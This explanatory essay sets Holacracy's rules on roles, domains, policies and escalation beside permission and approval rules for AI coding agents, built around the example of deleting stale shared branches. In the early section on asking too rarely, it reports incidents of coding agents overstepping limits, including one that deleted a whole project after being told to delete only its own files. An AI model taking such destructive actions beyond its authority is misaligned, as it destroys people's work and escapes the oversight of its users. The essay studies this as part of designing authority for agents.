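# Holacracy's rules on authority as a model for what an AI agent may decide alone

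## What an AI agent may decide alone, and what Holacracy is

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps by using software tools. Suppose a programmer tells one to tidy a code repository, which stores a program's files and their history. On the team's shared server, the agent finds forty branches that nobody has touched for months. A branch is a separate line of work in which someone can change the code without affecting everyone else's. The agent can delete the branches, or it can stop and ask. The programmer may well have wanted them deleted. But "tidy" is vague, and the programmer may have meant only the branches on their own machine. One of the forty may also hold the only copy of a colleague's unfinished work. This example is based on an incident in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering article from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models.

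Companies have long faced the same question about employees, and Holacracy is one of the more exact answers. It is a written system for running an organisation in which authority belongs to defined roles rather than to managers, and whoever fills a role may act without asking unless a rule forbids it. An agent with such a role would have clearer guidance than the word "tidy". It is less clear how much of the system would work for software.

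### How an agent acts, and what can stop it

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) concedes that "agent" has no agreed definition, and uses the word for any AI system that has tools for taking actions. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) adds that the model works in a loop, in which it plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts and repeats until it has finished or needs a person.

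Each action in the loop is a tool call, such as running a command, sending a message or changing a file. The model only produces text. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model writes a request for a tool, and a surrounding program, the harness, carries it out on the user's computer and returns the result. A session can run to hundreds of such rounds, all with the user's own privileges. The server would therefore accept a command to delete all forty branches, since it would accept that command from the programmer. This setup doesn't distinguish between what the agent can do and what it has the authority to do, so somebody has to write that distinction down.

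A permission rule is a setting that controls whether an agent can make a certain kind of tool call. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can write allow, deny and ask rules. An allow rule lets a call run, a deny rule blocks it, and an ask rule produces an approval prompt, which asks a person to allow or refuse that one call before it runs. The prompt shows the command, such as one that runs a program's tests. The user can answer yes or no, and can often also approve later commands of the same form. The harness enforces these rules, so a deny rule blocks a matching call whatever the model has concluded. An instruction to the agent such as "never delete a branch on the server" only influences what the model attempts.

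Escalation means passing a decision to a person, role or system with the authority to make it. An approval prompt is one way to do this. An agent can also stop on its own and ask the user a question. Anthropic found that Claude Code did so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, though the researchers warn that it may not stop at the right moments. An ask rule on deletion shows the programmer a prompt even if the model finds nothing doubtful about the forty branches, whereas without the rule, escalation depends on the model detecting that the request was vague.

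### Asking too often and asking too rarely

An agent with too little freedom can stall the work and tire the person who reviews it, while one with too much can do harm that nobody authorised.

People get tired of approving an agent's requests. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. One interviewee called reading and answering each request "exhausting". Another said that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the point of working faster. About a third of those who answered the survey's questions on permissions said they had grown less careful over time, which Salerno and colleagues think is an underestimate. Developers who review an agent's code carefully don't always review its actions as closely. For *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who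 use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review.

A reviewer in that state is a weak safeguard. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's prompts. Most of those prompts probably concern harmless commands, so the figure proves little. In a more direct test, the company paid 1,053 people to do coding work and, partway through each session, swapped the text of one prompt for a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts. These testers had no code of their own at stake, and Anthropic was arguing for a product that asks less, so people may do better in their ordinary work. But the decline over a session is what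 fatigue would produce, and it matches what the interviewees described.

Zhong and colleagues found evidence of the opposite error. They gathered 290 public reports of coding agents misusing their access to files and classed 158 of them as confirmed incidents. One agent, asked to delete only the files it had created, deleted all of the project's code. Where the researchers could tell whether recovery was possible, 40% of the incidents and demonstrated attacks involved a permanent loss. People write such reports when something has gone wrong, so the collection can't show how often that happens. When Anthropic had its model Claude classify nearly a million tool calls, 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, and 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions. Practitioners seem to recognize that deletion is risky. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues,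 69% were less likely to let an agent delete files than to grant it other permissions.

More prompts do not always make an agent safer, because a reviewer who has stopped reading them accidentally gives the agent too much freedom. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of those in which a person approved the actions, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for. The programmer with the forty branches would do better with a rule that requires a person's approval to delete shared branches and lets harmless calls go ahead. Somebody must decide who has authority over what before such a rule can be written.

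### Where Holacracy came from

Brian Robertson, an American programmer, spent most of the 2000s working on that problem as it arises among people. His 2014 account, *History of Holacracy*, begins in March 2001, when he left a well-paid job to found Ternary Software, where he wanted to test better ways of working together. The company first borrowed from agile software development, a family of methods built on self-organising teams and frequent changes of plan. In December 2004, one of his co-founders searched the web for collaborative decision-making methods and found sociocracy, a Dutch system from the 1960s and 1970s. Ternary took from it the word "circle" and the idea of an elected representative who joins the meetings of a broader group.

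Robertson soon grew dissatisfied with sociocracy because it left an ordinary management hierarchy in place outside its special meetings and had no vocabulary for recording who held authority over day-to-day decisions. Without clearly defined roles, he writes, a company can only fall back on "the boss decides" or "the group decides". People who use AI agents face a similar problem when they must choose between approving every tool call and approving none.

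He and his colleagues settled on the name Holacracy in 2006. Early the next year Robertson and Tom Thomison, an entrepreneur, founded HolacracyOne, a company to develop the system and offer it to other organisations. In May 2009 Robertson drafted version 1.0 of the constitution, the rulebook that an organisation adopts, and four more versions had followed by 2014. Domains, the things that one role alone controls, are the part of the constitution that bears most on what someone may do alone. They first appeared in version 3.0 under the name "scope" and took their full form in 4.0. Robertson calls them the basis of Holacracy's property rights, and is not sure that the versions without them truly distributed authority.

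When an organisation formally adopts version 5.0 of the Holacracy constitution, the people who hold power over the organisation become "Ratifiers". They cede their power to run it to the constitution's rules, except for any powers they have no authority to delegate. They can still amend or repeal the constitution in writing.

Robertson presented the changes in version 5.0 in February 2021, when most organisations practising Holacracy used version 4.1. Version 5.0 replaces the older text's "lead link" and "rep link" with a Circle Lead and a Circle Rep. The term "Role Lead" is also new, according to the support desk of GlassFrog, a program that organisations use to run Holacracy. Organisations can also now adopt the constitution one article at a time. The terms and rules below are from version 5.0 unless a passage names another version.

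### The terms of the constitution

The basic unit of Holacracy is the role, a defined function separate from the person who fills it, who is called the Role Lead. A role must have a name and at least one of a purpose, a domain, or an accountability. A purpose is a goal or potential for the role to pursue.

An accountability is an ongoing activity that colleagues can expect the role to carry out. A domain is an asset, process or other thing that the role alone may control and regulate. A policy is a written statement that grants or limits the authority of roles, or sets a special rule for them. For example, a software company might have a role named Repository Steward. One accountability might be removing unused branches. If the role's domain were the branches on the shared server, a programmer in another role would need the steward's permission to delete one. A policy might forbid every role,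 including the steward's, from deleting unfinished work without asking the person who wrote it.

A Partner is a member of the organisation who has agreed to abide by the constitution.

A circle is a group of roles and policies that serve one purpose within a broader role. If the steward's work grew too large, the steward could divide it among smaller roles, such as one for branches and one for backups, which would form a circle within the original role. The steward would then be the Circle Lead, who assigns people to the circle's roles and may set its priorities. A Circle Lead may give a role only to someone willing to fill it, and may take it back at any time. In version 4.1, the lead link had a duty to set priorities, but the current Circle Lead has the authority to do so without being required to, according to Holacracy's guide to the core roles.

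The Circle Rep takes a circle's problems to the broader circle. The constitution calls such a problem a "tension", a gap that a Role Lead sees between how a role works and how it could work. The circle's members elect the Circle Rep, and the Circle Lead may not hold both posts in the same circle, so members can raise problems with the broader circle without going through the person who assigns their work.

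### Why compare the two

Both problems call for written limits on what someone may do unsupervised. Most companies leave many such limits unwritten, and a new programmer learns from colleagues not to delete another person's branch. Holacracy gives unwritten expectations no force. Under the Holacracy constitution, a Partner's constraints come from the constitution's text, the roles and policies that its processes produce, and the Partner's legal duties. An agent starting a task resembles an employee who has learned none of the company's customs, so a system that makes people write authority down is a natural place to look for help.

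It may also supply a category that permission settings lack. A coding agent's allow, ask and deny rules mostly sort tool calls by the tool, the wording of a command or the location of a file. A domain sorts actions by whose property they affect, which matters here because some of the forty branches may belong to someone else. Others have already linked Holacracy to AI. In a post on organisations that hand coordination from managers to AI, the United Nations University treats it as an earlier attempt to do without managers.

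There are two main doubts about the comparison. First, the constitution relies on colleagues having time to read and answer requests, but an agent can make tool calls faster than people can review them. Second, a Partner has agreed to be bound by the rules, and an AI agent cannot agree to them as a human member does.

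## What a Holacracy role may decide without asking

Most of Holacracy's rules on what people may do alone are in Article 4 of its constitution (version 5.0), "Distributed Authority". A Role Lead may take any action that serves the role's purpose or accountabilities, as long as it breaks no rule in the constitution. A colleague who wants to stop the action has to find a rule against it.

Robertson's *Rule of Law & Property Rights in Organizations* gives an example from HolacracyOne, which had a role called Social Media Butterfly. The role was accountable for posting short pieces of content to social media and to websites that accept contributions. Whoever filled it could comment on someone's blog without asking anybody, but could not add a Facebook link to the company's training handouts, because those were another role's domain.

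An organisation can adopt Holacracy's constitution without Article 4. Holacracy's guide to the core roles says that Role Leads must then follow any direction from a Circle Lead. *Distributed Authority*, HolacracyOne's summary of the article, adds that they should ask the Circle Lead whenever they are unsure what a role's wording means. An AI agent told to ask whenever it is unsure is in a similar position, because somebody else interprets its role.

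Role Leads may judge for themselves which useful action is worth most to the organisation, but under Article 2 a circle's official priorities override their own opinion.

### Four questions before acting

HolacracyOne's support desk offers a checklist to people who are unsure of their authority. HolacracyOne wrote it for version 4.1, and it needs only a few changes to fit version 5.0:

1. Does the action serve the role's purpose or one of its accountabilities? If not, the role gives no authority for it.
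2. Does it violate a policy of the role, or of any circle that contains the role? If so, someone must change the policy first.
3. Does it affect a domain? If so, the need for permission depends on who holds the domain and sometimes on how hard the effect would be to undo.
4. Does it spend money, dispose of significant property or significantly limit the organisation's rights? If so, a role that controls those resources must authorise it.

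An action must satisfy all four rules. For instance, permission to redesign part of a website doesn't authorise anyone to pay a designer. The constitution lets people break some of these rules, under certain conditions, when waiting would lose much of an action's value.

### Policies

A Role Lead must obey the policies of the role, of the circle around it and of every broader circle, up to the one that covers the whole organisation. Someone in a small circle can therefore break a policy that is not in that circle's own records. HolacracyOne has a policy on passwords for company accounts that give access to assets or sensitive data. Anyone who uses such a password must make it strong, use it nowhere else and store it securely.

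HolacracyOne's *Holacracy Basics* guide to policies explains that most policies have an if-then form. A policy can attach a condition to an action, such as requiring anyone who borrows the company car to fill the tank afterward. It can't simply order someone to act, so "Marketing will publish a quarterly newsletter" would be invalid as a policy. That expectation belongs in an accountability. Permission rules for coding agents have much the same form.

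Policies can also widen what people may do. A role that keeps receiving the same request about its domain can publish a policy that grants it to everyone in advance. The circle that delegated the domain can still make policies about it, and these override the role's own policies. The guide compares this to a parent who makes a child wear a helmet on the child's own bicycle.

### Domains

The domain rule depends on who controls the thing that an action would affect.

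| Who holds the domain | When a Role Lead needs permission |
|---|---|
| The Role Lead's own role | Never, under the domain rule |
| A circle that contains the role and has not delegated the domain further | Only if the Role Lead believes the effect will be substantially difficult or expensive to undo |
| A role or circle that does not contain the Role Lead's role | Before exerting control over the domain or causing a material impact on it |
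| An independent person or organisation outside the company | Before exerting control over the domain or causing a material impact on it |

The test for a containing circle's domains also covers anything the circle is allowed to affect, such as equipment that another circle lets it use.

Cowan (2017), in the *Holacracy Basics* guide to domains, compares a circle's domain to family property. If a Marketing circle holds the company's website and hasn't delegated it, any role in Marketing can change the site. Once the circle gives the website to a Webmaster role, the other roles in Marketing need the Webmaster's permission like everyone else.

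A circle can delegate only what it controls. Cowan imagines a Marketing circle that grants the website to a Sales circle inside it, although the website belongs to the whole company. The grant has no force outside Marketing. Likewise, a person can't give an AI agent authority they don't have. If the programmer with the forty branches had no right to delete colleagues' work, telling the agent to "tidy" could not give it that right.

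The reversibility test covers only the property that a circle's roles share. The domain rule lets a Role Lead make an irreversible change to the role's own domain without permission. The spending rule still restricts some of these changes, because disposing of significant property counts as spending.

HolacracyOne's earlier policy on hard-to-change decisions went further than the constitution's test. In July 2016, it covered any decision, in any role, that could have a significant impact and would be significantly difficult or expensive to undo (HolacracyOne, 2016). The person making the decision had to tell the colleagues it might affect, wait, answer their questions and resolve any valid objection. A Lead Link could let the decision go ahead anyway by ruling that the objection mattered far less than the problem the decision was meant to solve. HolacracyOne's *General Company Proposal* (2017)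 changed "significantly" to "substantially", the word that version 5.0 of the constitution uses. This suggests that the constitution's test grew out of the policy, although the test leaves out decisions within a role's own domain. A company that gave a role to an AI agent would have good reason to include those decisions again, since the agent could wipe its own role's records as easily as anyone else's.

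Each domain takes up other people's time, because it adds something they must ask about. Cowan warns of a "land grab" in newly converted companies, where people claim a domain over whatever they care about. An accountability would usually be enough to show that the work is theirs.

A single domain can change whether a programmer may delete any of the forty branches without asking. If nobody had delegated the branches, a programmer in the circle that controlled the shared server could delete any branch that seemed easy to restore. If the branches were a Repository Steward's domain, the programmer might need permission even for a deletion that would take a minute to reverse.

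### Asking and announcing

A Role Lead who needs permission can ask whoever controls the domain. Under Article 2, that person must agree unless they see a reason why the action would reduce their ability to carry out their own role's purpose or accountabilities, and they must explain any such reason. They can't refuse merely because they think the plan is a waste of the Role Lead's time.

A role holder must answer requests promptly, and generally before doing their own work, but may answer them in batches. This rule suits colleagues who send each other a few requests a day better than it suits an agent.

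Under version 4.1 of Holacracy's constitution, a Role Lead needed the owner's permission to affect another role's domain. Version 5.0 also lets a Role Lead announce an intention to take a specific action and invite anyone with a relevant domain to object. If nobody objects within a reasonable time, the Role Lead has permission for that one action, covering the domains of every role that the announcement reached. A Role Lead may assume that a written announcement has reached everyone who typically reads the channel where it appeared.

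Announcing a planned action helps when the Role Lead doesn't know who holds a domain, or when the action affects several domains at once. Silence counts as permission only for domains that roles in the organisation hold, so a company can't post a message in its own chat program and treat a client's silence as agreement.

Silence is weak evidence of consent if nobody has read the message. An AI agent could post more announcements in an hour than its colleagues would read in a day, and they would probably stop looking. Once they no longer typically read the channel, the agent could not assume that its announcements had reached them, and it would no longer have permission under the rule. It might not notice, because the silence would look the same.

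An organisation can deal with this by policy, because HolacracyOne's *Rules that Can Be Modified in Holacracy v5.0* includes the announcement procedure among the defaults that a policy may change. A circle could keep treating silence as permission when a person proposes something, but require an explicit yes when an agent does. It could also cap the number of announcements an agent may have open at one time.

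### Money

A Role Lead may take most actions without permission, but may not spend money or other assets until a role that already controls them has authorised it. Holding a domain gives no right to spend unless the circle explicitly says so. Cowan illustrates this with a Webmaster who sells the company's website for a great price.

To get authorisation, the Role Lead announces the planned spending in writing, giving the reason and naming the role that will spend the money. The announcement must go where everyone who leads the authorising role, or a role inside it, will typically see it. The Role Lead then waits a reasonable time. Any recipient can escalate the spending for further consideration, and the Role Lead may not go ahead until that recipient, or someone who leads the authorising role, withdraws the escalation.

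This is stricter than the domain rule. The people who can stop a purchase include colleagues with no domain at stake, and they don't have to show that it would harm their own roles. Authorisation is also easier to lose, since a leader of the role that gave it can revoke it at any time.

*From Bosses to Processes* recounts that one of Robertson's roles at HolacracyOne used to approve all of the company's spending. A team member once asked him for money for something that made no sense to him. When he questioned her, she said it made no sense to her either, but a colleague had asked for it and she had passed the request on for him to decide. Robertson concluded that requiring his approval had encouraged people to stop using their own judgment, and he began to loosen the company's control of spending. The same thing could happen when a person approves an AI agent's requests, if whoever wrote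 the agent's instructions relies on the reviewer to catch bad ideas and the reviewer assumes that somebody has already thought them through.

The constitution leaves the length of a "reasonable time" open, so organisations have set their own. In August 2016, HolacracyOne (2016) adopted these limits:

| Amount | What the spender had to do |
|---|---|
| Under $20 | Nothing beforehand |
| $20 to $100 | Announce the spending at the time or promptly afterwards |
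| $100 or more | Wait at least 72 hours after the announcement, or 48 hours after answering the last clarifying question if that was later |
| $2,000 or more | Also find two colleagues who would make the same decision in that role |

People with an urgent need could spend without waiting, but they had to go through the process afterwards. They lost this privilege if the spending would have failed the normal process, if they changed their minds after hearing reactions, or if any partner said they were misusing it. Two holders of the Spending Guardian role could restore it. The scheme relied on people caring whether they kept the privilege. Whoever controls an AI agent's permissions could withdraw the privilege directly, whether or not the agent cared.

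Other organisations have chosen very different figures. One *Spending policy* requires no wait below €5,000 and three working days between €5,000 and €25,000. Organisations also differ in how people give notice. HolacracyOne required people to notify everyone in a dedicated channel on Slack, a workplace messaging program. *Constitution 5.0 Changes*, another organisation's note to its members, has them enter their intentions in a shared spreadsheet. People are more likely to miss a new spreadsheet row than a message that alerts them, so their silence is weaker evidence that they agree.

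### Five actions by a consulting role

HolacracyOne publishes its own roles, and one of them, Consulting Services, is an example of how the rules combine. In April 2026, HolacracyOne listed three domains for it: the company's consulting services, their pricing, and private events that deal closely with one client's situation. The role belongs to the General Company circle, along with Sales & Marketing and several others.

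Suppose the consultant who leads Consulting Services is considering five actions. The roles and domains are HolacracyOne's, but the folder in the last action is invented.

| Action | May the consultant go ahead? |
|---|---|
| Hold a private video session on one client's structure | Yes. Private client events are the role's own domain. |
| Raise the standard price of consulting | Not yet. The consultant must go through the roles responsible for pricing. |
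| Offer one client less than the standard price | Not yet. The discount needs approval as a pricing decision or as spending. |
| Put the new price on the company's website | Only with permission from the Website role inside Sales & Marketing. |
| Permanently delete a company-wide folder of old client reports that no role holds as a domain | Only with permission from whoever leads General Company, or by announcement, because the loss would be hard to undo. Renaming the folder would be free. |

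To raise the price, the consultant needs permission from the Coaching Business Manager, unless they fill that role too. Pricing is one of Consulting Services' domains, but Consulting Services has its own internal circle, in which the Coaching Business Manager controls the pricing of the circle's offerings. Colleagues elsewhere in the company can treat Consulting Services as the holder of the domain and needn't know how it divides the work.

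A company policy (HolacracyOne, 2014) also required anyone changing a price for customers to first propose the change to the Pricing Strategy role and the role accountable for setting that price, and to resolve any objections. Pricing Strategy was still on the company's list of roles in 2026, and was accountable for reviewing price changes. If the policy is still in force, the consultant can't publish a new price until that review is over, despite holding the domain.

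The discount falls under a separate policy. HolacracyOne's (2017) version normally lets a person filling a role offer only prices that fit a published pricing model. They may charge more than the standard price if they believe the work isn't worth doing for less. To charge less, they need approval from whoever could change the pricing model, or they must get the difference authorised as if the company were spending it. Under the second option, a consultant who gave a client $3,000 off would have to announce the $3,000 like any other expense, and anyone who received the announcement could halt it. Without this policy, the domain rule would let someone whose role controlled prices give away the company's income without asking anyone.

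To change the website, the consultant could ask the Website role directly. That role would have to agree unless it saw harm to its own work, such as a clash with a redesign. The consultant could also announce the change in a channel that the Website role reads and wait for objections.

Anyone who read only the domains of Consulting Services would reach the wrong conclusion about the price rise. The consultant needs to check the role's own record, the roles inside its circle and the policies of every circle around it, some of which may be more than ten years old. Few employees would do all of that before each decision. An AI agent could do it every time if the company kept the records complete and up to date, so this part of Holacracy may suit software better than people.

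### What the rules leave to judgment

Even with complete records, someone has to decide what the words mean. Another role's domain is off limits only if the impact would be "material". In Cowan's example of a neighbour's car, looking at it probably has no impact and driving it away certainly does, but people may disagree about touching it or trying the door. The impact also depends on the kind of domain, since driving a car affects the car, but a manager who hires someone through another role's hiring process hasn't affected the process.

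Article 4 lets any Partner use reasonable judgment to interpret the constitution, the roles and the policies, and act on that interpretation. The Partner must read a circle's rules in light of its purpose and accountabilities, and follow any official rulings. HolacracyOne gives the example of a role accountable for "supporting consultants with delivery logistics". Whoever fills it may decide that this includes checking that a venue is suitable but not booking the consultants' flights.

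When two Partners disagree, either can ask the Secretary of an affected circle, an elected role that keeps the circle's records, to rule. Everyone must follow the ruling until the relevant text or context changes, but either party can appeal to the Secretary of a broader circle, who may overrule it. A Secretary can also strike out a policy that breaks the constitution, such as one ordering Marketing to publish a newsletter.

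If the Secretary publishes the reasoning behind a ruling, later Secretaries of that circle and the circles inside it must try to follow that reasoning, unless a compelling new circumstance makes it obsolete. The organisation gradually builds up precedents on what its own vague words mean. These precedents could be more useful to an AI agent than the rules themselves, because they would show whether particular cases count as "material" or "hard to undo".

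But nobody has to consult the Secretary before acting, and most disputes will start only when someone notices what a colleague has done. This is often tolerable among people, since a colleague who misreads a rule may act on it once or twice before somebody complains. An agent could apply the same misreading to all forty branches in a few seconds. The reversibility test is especially vulnerable to such mistakes because it depends on what the Role Lead believes. An agent that wrongly believed every branch had a copy elsewhere would see no need to ask permission, and a later ruling could not restore the colleague's work.

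## How Holacracy passes problems upward and changes a role's authority

Most requests for permission in Holacracy go directly to whoever holds the domain, not up from one Circle Lead to the next, even though a chart of its nested circles looks like a chain of command. HolacracyOne advises someone who needs something from a broader circle to go straight to the person in the relevant role, if they know which role that is. Role Leads do sometimes ask upward, for instance before making a hard-to-undo change to something the whole circle shares.

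Circles are linked by Circle Leads, who mainly carry purpose and priorities down, and Circle Reps, who mainly carry up problems that their circle can't solve.

### What a Circle Lead can do

Under Holacracy's constitution, whoever fills a role is also the Circle Lead of the circle inside it. The Circle Lead of a broader circle therefore chooses the Circle Leads of the circles within it by assigning those roles. The outermost circle has no Circle Lead unless one of its policies creates one.

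A Circle Lead may give one role to several people and limit each to part of the work. Two programmers could both be Repository Steward, one for the website's code and the other for the mobile app's. If nobody fills a role, the Circle Lead has to cover it. If only non-Partners fill it, the Circle Lead has to cover any of a Partner's duties in the role that they aren't carrying out. That rule could matter for an AI agent, which wouldn't be a Partner.

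When the work of two roles conflicts, the Circle Lead may decide which matters more. The Circle Lead may also publish strategies, which are rules of thumb for setting priorities. One example in HolacracyOne's *Holacracy Glossary* is "Delight customers even over selling quickly."

None of this amounts to a general power to veto a Role Lead's decisions. In *Holacracy Lead Link 101*, Cowan suggests that a lead who is asked for approval should reply, "I don't have the authority to decide that for you." The lead may add an opinion, which the Role Lead is free to ignore. Cowan thinks being a lead should take about a tenth of someone's working time, and that other processes should handle hiring, firing and pay.

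A Circle Lead can still stop a decision indirectly, by ranking other work above it or by taking the role away from the person who made it. Cowan compares removal to a coach taking a player out of a game without dropping them from the team. Even so, a Role Lead who fears losing the role may start asking for approval that the rules don't require. HolacracyOne (2014) restricted removals. Role assignments normally lasted until the end of the calendar year, and nobody could lose a role more than a month early if either the Lead Link or the Rep Link objected. A company would have less reason to protect an AI agent this way, because being able to withdraw its role at once is a safeguard.

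A circle can also move some of the Circle Lead's powers to another role. In *Why Isn't the Lead Link Elected?*, Cowan gives the example of a Customer Advocate who chooses people for a Customer Service Rep role.

### What a Circle Rep does

A Circle Rep is accountable for understanding the tensions that Role Leads bring, working out which belong in a broader circle, and getting those resolved there. The Rep joins the broader circle and can represent the inner one just as its Circle Lead can. The Rep may also bring a guest to a meeting of the broader circle to help with a specific tension, as long as the Rep sees that tension too.

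Any member of a circle can call an election for Circle Rep at any time. Each member names one candidate on a signed ballot, and nobody may abstain. The Facilitator, an elected role that runs the circle's meetings, shares the nominations, and the members explain their choices. Members may then change their nominations, and the Facilitator proposes the candidate with the most nominations. If a member objects, the Facilitator may try to resolve the objection or drop that candidate and propose another.

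Robertson's first company, Ternary Software, tried electing a lead as well. About 95% of the voters chose a well-liked project manager who had never led a software team. Robertson knew the man had failed at similar work and objected, but to colleagues this looked like the boss overruling their vote. Cowan concludes that people are better at choosing someone to speak for them than at judging skills they can't easily see, although the evidence is only a couple of anecdotes.

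Holacracy bars one person from being both Circle Lead and Circle Rep, which lets the Rep balance the Lead. Organization Builders' *How Lead Links Lead*, a guide to the older version of these roles, calls the Lead the "downward channel" and the Rep the "upward channel". ArcherPoint's *Holacracy*, a review of Robertson's book, quotes a passage in which one of the Rep's main functions is "guarding the autonomy and sustainability of the sub-circle" (the inner circle). Suppose a Circle Lead keeps accepting more work than the circle can do. If the Lead were the circle's only representative, the broader circle might never hear about it.

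The protection is incomplete because a Circle Lead can take away the Rep's other roles. HolacracyOne's 2014 policy addressed this by passing the Rep's say to the circle's longest-serving member other than the Rep and the Lead when the Rep was the one facing early removal.

### One tension, from a Role Lead to a changed policy

Cowan gives the example of a circle that wants to set a rule on who may update the customer email list but doesn't control the list. The circle can ask for control of the list as a "domain", or pass the problem up through its Rep until it reaches the circle that controls the list.

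A company's outermost circle, General Company, contains a Support circle and a Marketing circle. General Company controls the email list and hasn't delegated that control. In Support, the Role Lead for Customer Requests takes people off the list when they ask the company to stop emailing them. In Marketing, the Role Lead for Campaigns then imports addresses from an old spreadsheet, and a dozen of the people Support removed receive a newsletter.

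The Role Lead for Customer Requests asks Campaigns to remove the twelve addresses. This is an ordinary sideways request, and Campaigns agrees. A month later the same thing happens with a different spreadsheet. Asking each time isn't working, so the Role Lead wants a rule.

Support can't make a policy that would help, because its policies can limit only the roles inside Support, and Campaigns is in Marketing. The Role Lead explains the problem to Support's Circle Rep, who agrees that it belongs in General Company. The Rep then sends a written proposal to all of General Company's members: "Anyone who imports addresses into the customer email list must first remove everyone who has asked to leave it."

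Marketing's Circle Lead objects that Campaigns would have to check thousands of addresses by hand before every newsletter. The Rep then adds an accountability for Support to keep an up-to-date file of people who have left the list, so that Campaigns can check its addresses against the file automatically. Nobody objects to the new version, so General Company adopts it. The policy applies in every circle inside General Company, and it binds Campaigns even though its Role Lead took no part in the decision. The Role Lead for Customer Requests never needed the approval of Support's Circle Lead.

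### How a circle considers a proposal

Any member of a circle may propose a change to its roles or policies, in a meeting or in writing outside one. The proposer must be able to describe a tension that affects one of the roles they represent, give an actual past or present example of it, and explain how the proposal would have reduced it in that example. Support's Rep could give the newsletters as the example. The Facilitator must discard a proposal that clearly fails any of these tests.

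The demand for an actual example keeps people from writing rules against problems they have only imagined. A programmer might still be able to limit what an AI agent can delete without waiting for a loss. If the agent can already delete colleagues' branches and no rule stops it, that may count as a present example of the tension. If it doesn't count, the demand seems a poor fit for AI agents, since a limit on deletion is most useful before an agent has deleted anything important.

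In a meeting, the other members first ask questions about the proposal and then react to it one at a time, without discussion. The proposer can then choose whether to amend it. Next, the Facilitator asks each person whether they see any reason adopting the proposal would cause harm.

### When a concern counts as an Objection

A concern counts as an Objection only if the member raising it can give a reasonable argument that it meets all four of the constitution's criteria, so disliking a proposal isn't enough to block it. The examples in the table are concerns that someone might raise about the original email policy.

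| The proposal would... | A concern that fails this criterion |
|---|---|
| Reduce the circle's capacity to carry out its purpose or accountabilities | "We don't need this policy." An unnecessary policy isn't necessarily harmful. |
| Limit a role that the objector represents in the circle | "This will slow down Sales," from someone who doesn't represent Sales. |
| Create a new tension | "The list is full of old addresses." That would be true without the policy. |
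| Necessarily cause the harm, or possibly cause significant harm before the circle could adapt | "A newsletter might go out an hour late." The circle could change the policy if that happened. |

A concern counts as an objection, even if it doesn't meet the criteria, when adopting the proposal would break the constitution. If Support had tried to adopt a policy binding Marketing's roles, any member of Support could have objected on that ground.

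The criterion about future harm causes the most confusion. Cowan, in *Facilitator Basics*, illustrates it with a neighbour who buys either a guitar or a grizzly bear. A worry that the bear might escape counts, because it would be too late to act once it had, but a worry that the guitar will be too loud doesn't, because people could deal with the noise when it came. By the same reasoning, a programmer could object to a policy that let an AI agent delete shared branches without approval. The programmer would only have to show that the agent might delete the only copy of someone's work before the circle could change the policy, not that it was likely to.

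To test for this criterion, Cowan put a question on HolacracyOne's meeting card that asked objectors whether they knew an impact would occur or were anticipating it. Cowan apologises for the question in *Raising Valid Objections*, saying it "has probably done more harm than good". Every Objection is about a change that hasn't happened yet, so Facilitators who took the question literally rejected valid ones. The proper test is whether the objector's evidence is available now. Someone who has to collect their children in an hour already knows they can't go to the beach, but someone who expects it to be crowded is guessing. Cowan warns that people who come to believe Objections don't work will start to bypass the governance process.

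HolacracyOne's *Governance Meeting Card* (2024) still includes a question about anticipation, but answering yes only leads to another question: whether the proposal is "safe enough to try".

### What the Facilitator may judge

A Facilitator may check whether the objector has given a logical argument for each criterion, but not whether the argument is accurate or the problem is important. Cowan compares this to asking someone for a verb that describes what they did yesterday. The Facilitator can reject "cat" because it is a noun, but must accept "time-traveling", even though that answer can't be true.

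This rule keeps the Facilitator from becoming a manager who decides which problems are real, but it also lets a false Objection hold up a good proposal. Marketing's Circle Lead might claim that checking the addresses would take two days when it would take ten minutes, and the Facilitator couldn't dismiss the Objection for being false. The rule favours people who argue fluently, which would be a serious weakness if a language model were allowed to raise Objections.

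### Integration

A valid Objection starts a step called integration, in which the members look for an amendment that removes the Objection and still addresses the proposer's tension. The Facilitator usually begins by asking the objector what could be added or changed. Cowan advises Facilitators to ask the objector whether an idea would resolve the Objection and, if so, to ask the proposer whether it would still address the tension, without waiting for everyone to agree on it. Once the members have dealt with every Objection, they get another chance to object to the amended proposal.

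The objector and the proposer must both try to resolve an Objection. The Facilitator must drop the Objection if the objector isn't trying in good faith to find a solution, which gives some protection against people who invent problems to cause delay. If the objector suggests an amendment and argues that it would work, the objector can require the proposer to explain why it would fail in at least one of the proposer's examples, and the proposal is dropped if the proposer can't or won't explain.

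Sometimes nobody in the meeting knows enough to settle the matter. In Cowan's example, one role proposes cutting prices by 10%, another objects, and they argue over whether 3%, 5% or 15% would be better. Cowan advises creating a role accountable for defining pricing models instead of arguing about the number. The circle then decides who has authority over prices, and that role sets them.

### Absent members and later changes

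The Secretary must give members reasonable notice of a governance meeting, but the meeting needs no quorum unless a policy sets one. Members who miss it count as having had their chance to object. A member could therefore return from holiday to find that their role had lost a domain. The rule is stricter outside meetings, where every member must confirm that they have no Objections. A circle may set a deadline for replies, after which it can treat silence as confirmation.

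An absent member can't undo the decision alone, but can propose another change or ask for a special meeting, which the Secretary must schedule promptly. Because members can always reopen a policy, they don't have to get it right the first time.

HolacracyOne changed its policy on hard-to-change decisions three times in sixteen months. The first change, in January 2016, is recorded in its *General Company Governance Meeting Minutes* (2016). Until then, the policy covered a "major decision" and required people to tell the roles it might significantly affect. The new version covered any hard-to-undo decision that could have a significant impact, and required people to also tell colleagues who might have useful information. In July, HolacracyOne added a requirement to give those colleagues time to address any tensions the decision would cause. In May 2017, it made a small wording change outside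 a meeting. Each change altered what people had to do before a whole class of decisions, rather than settling a particular one.

### When the process breaks down

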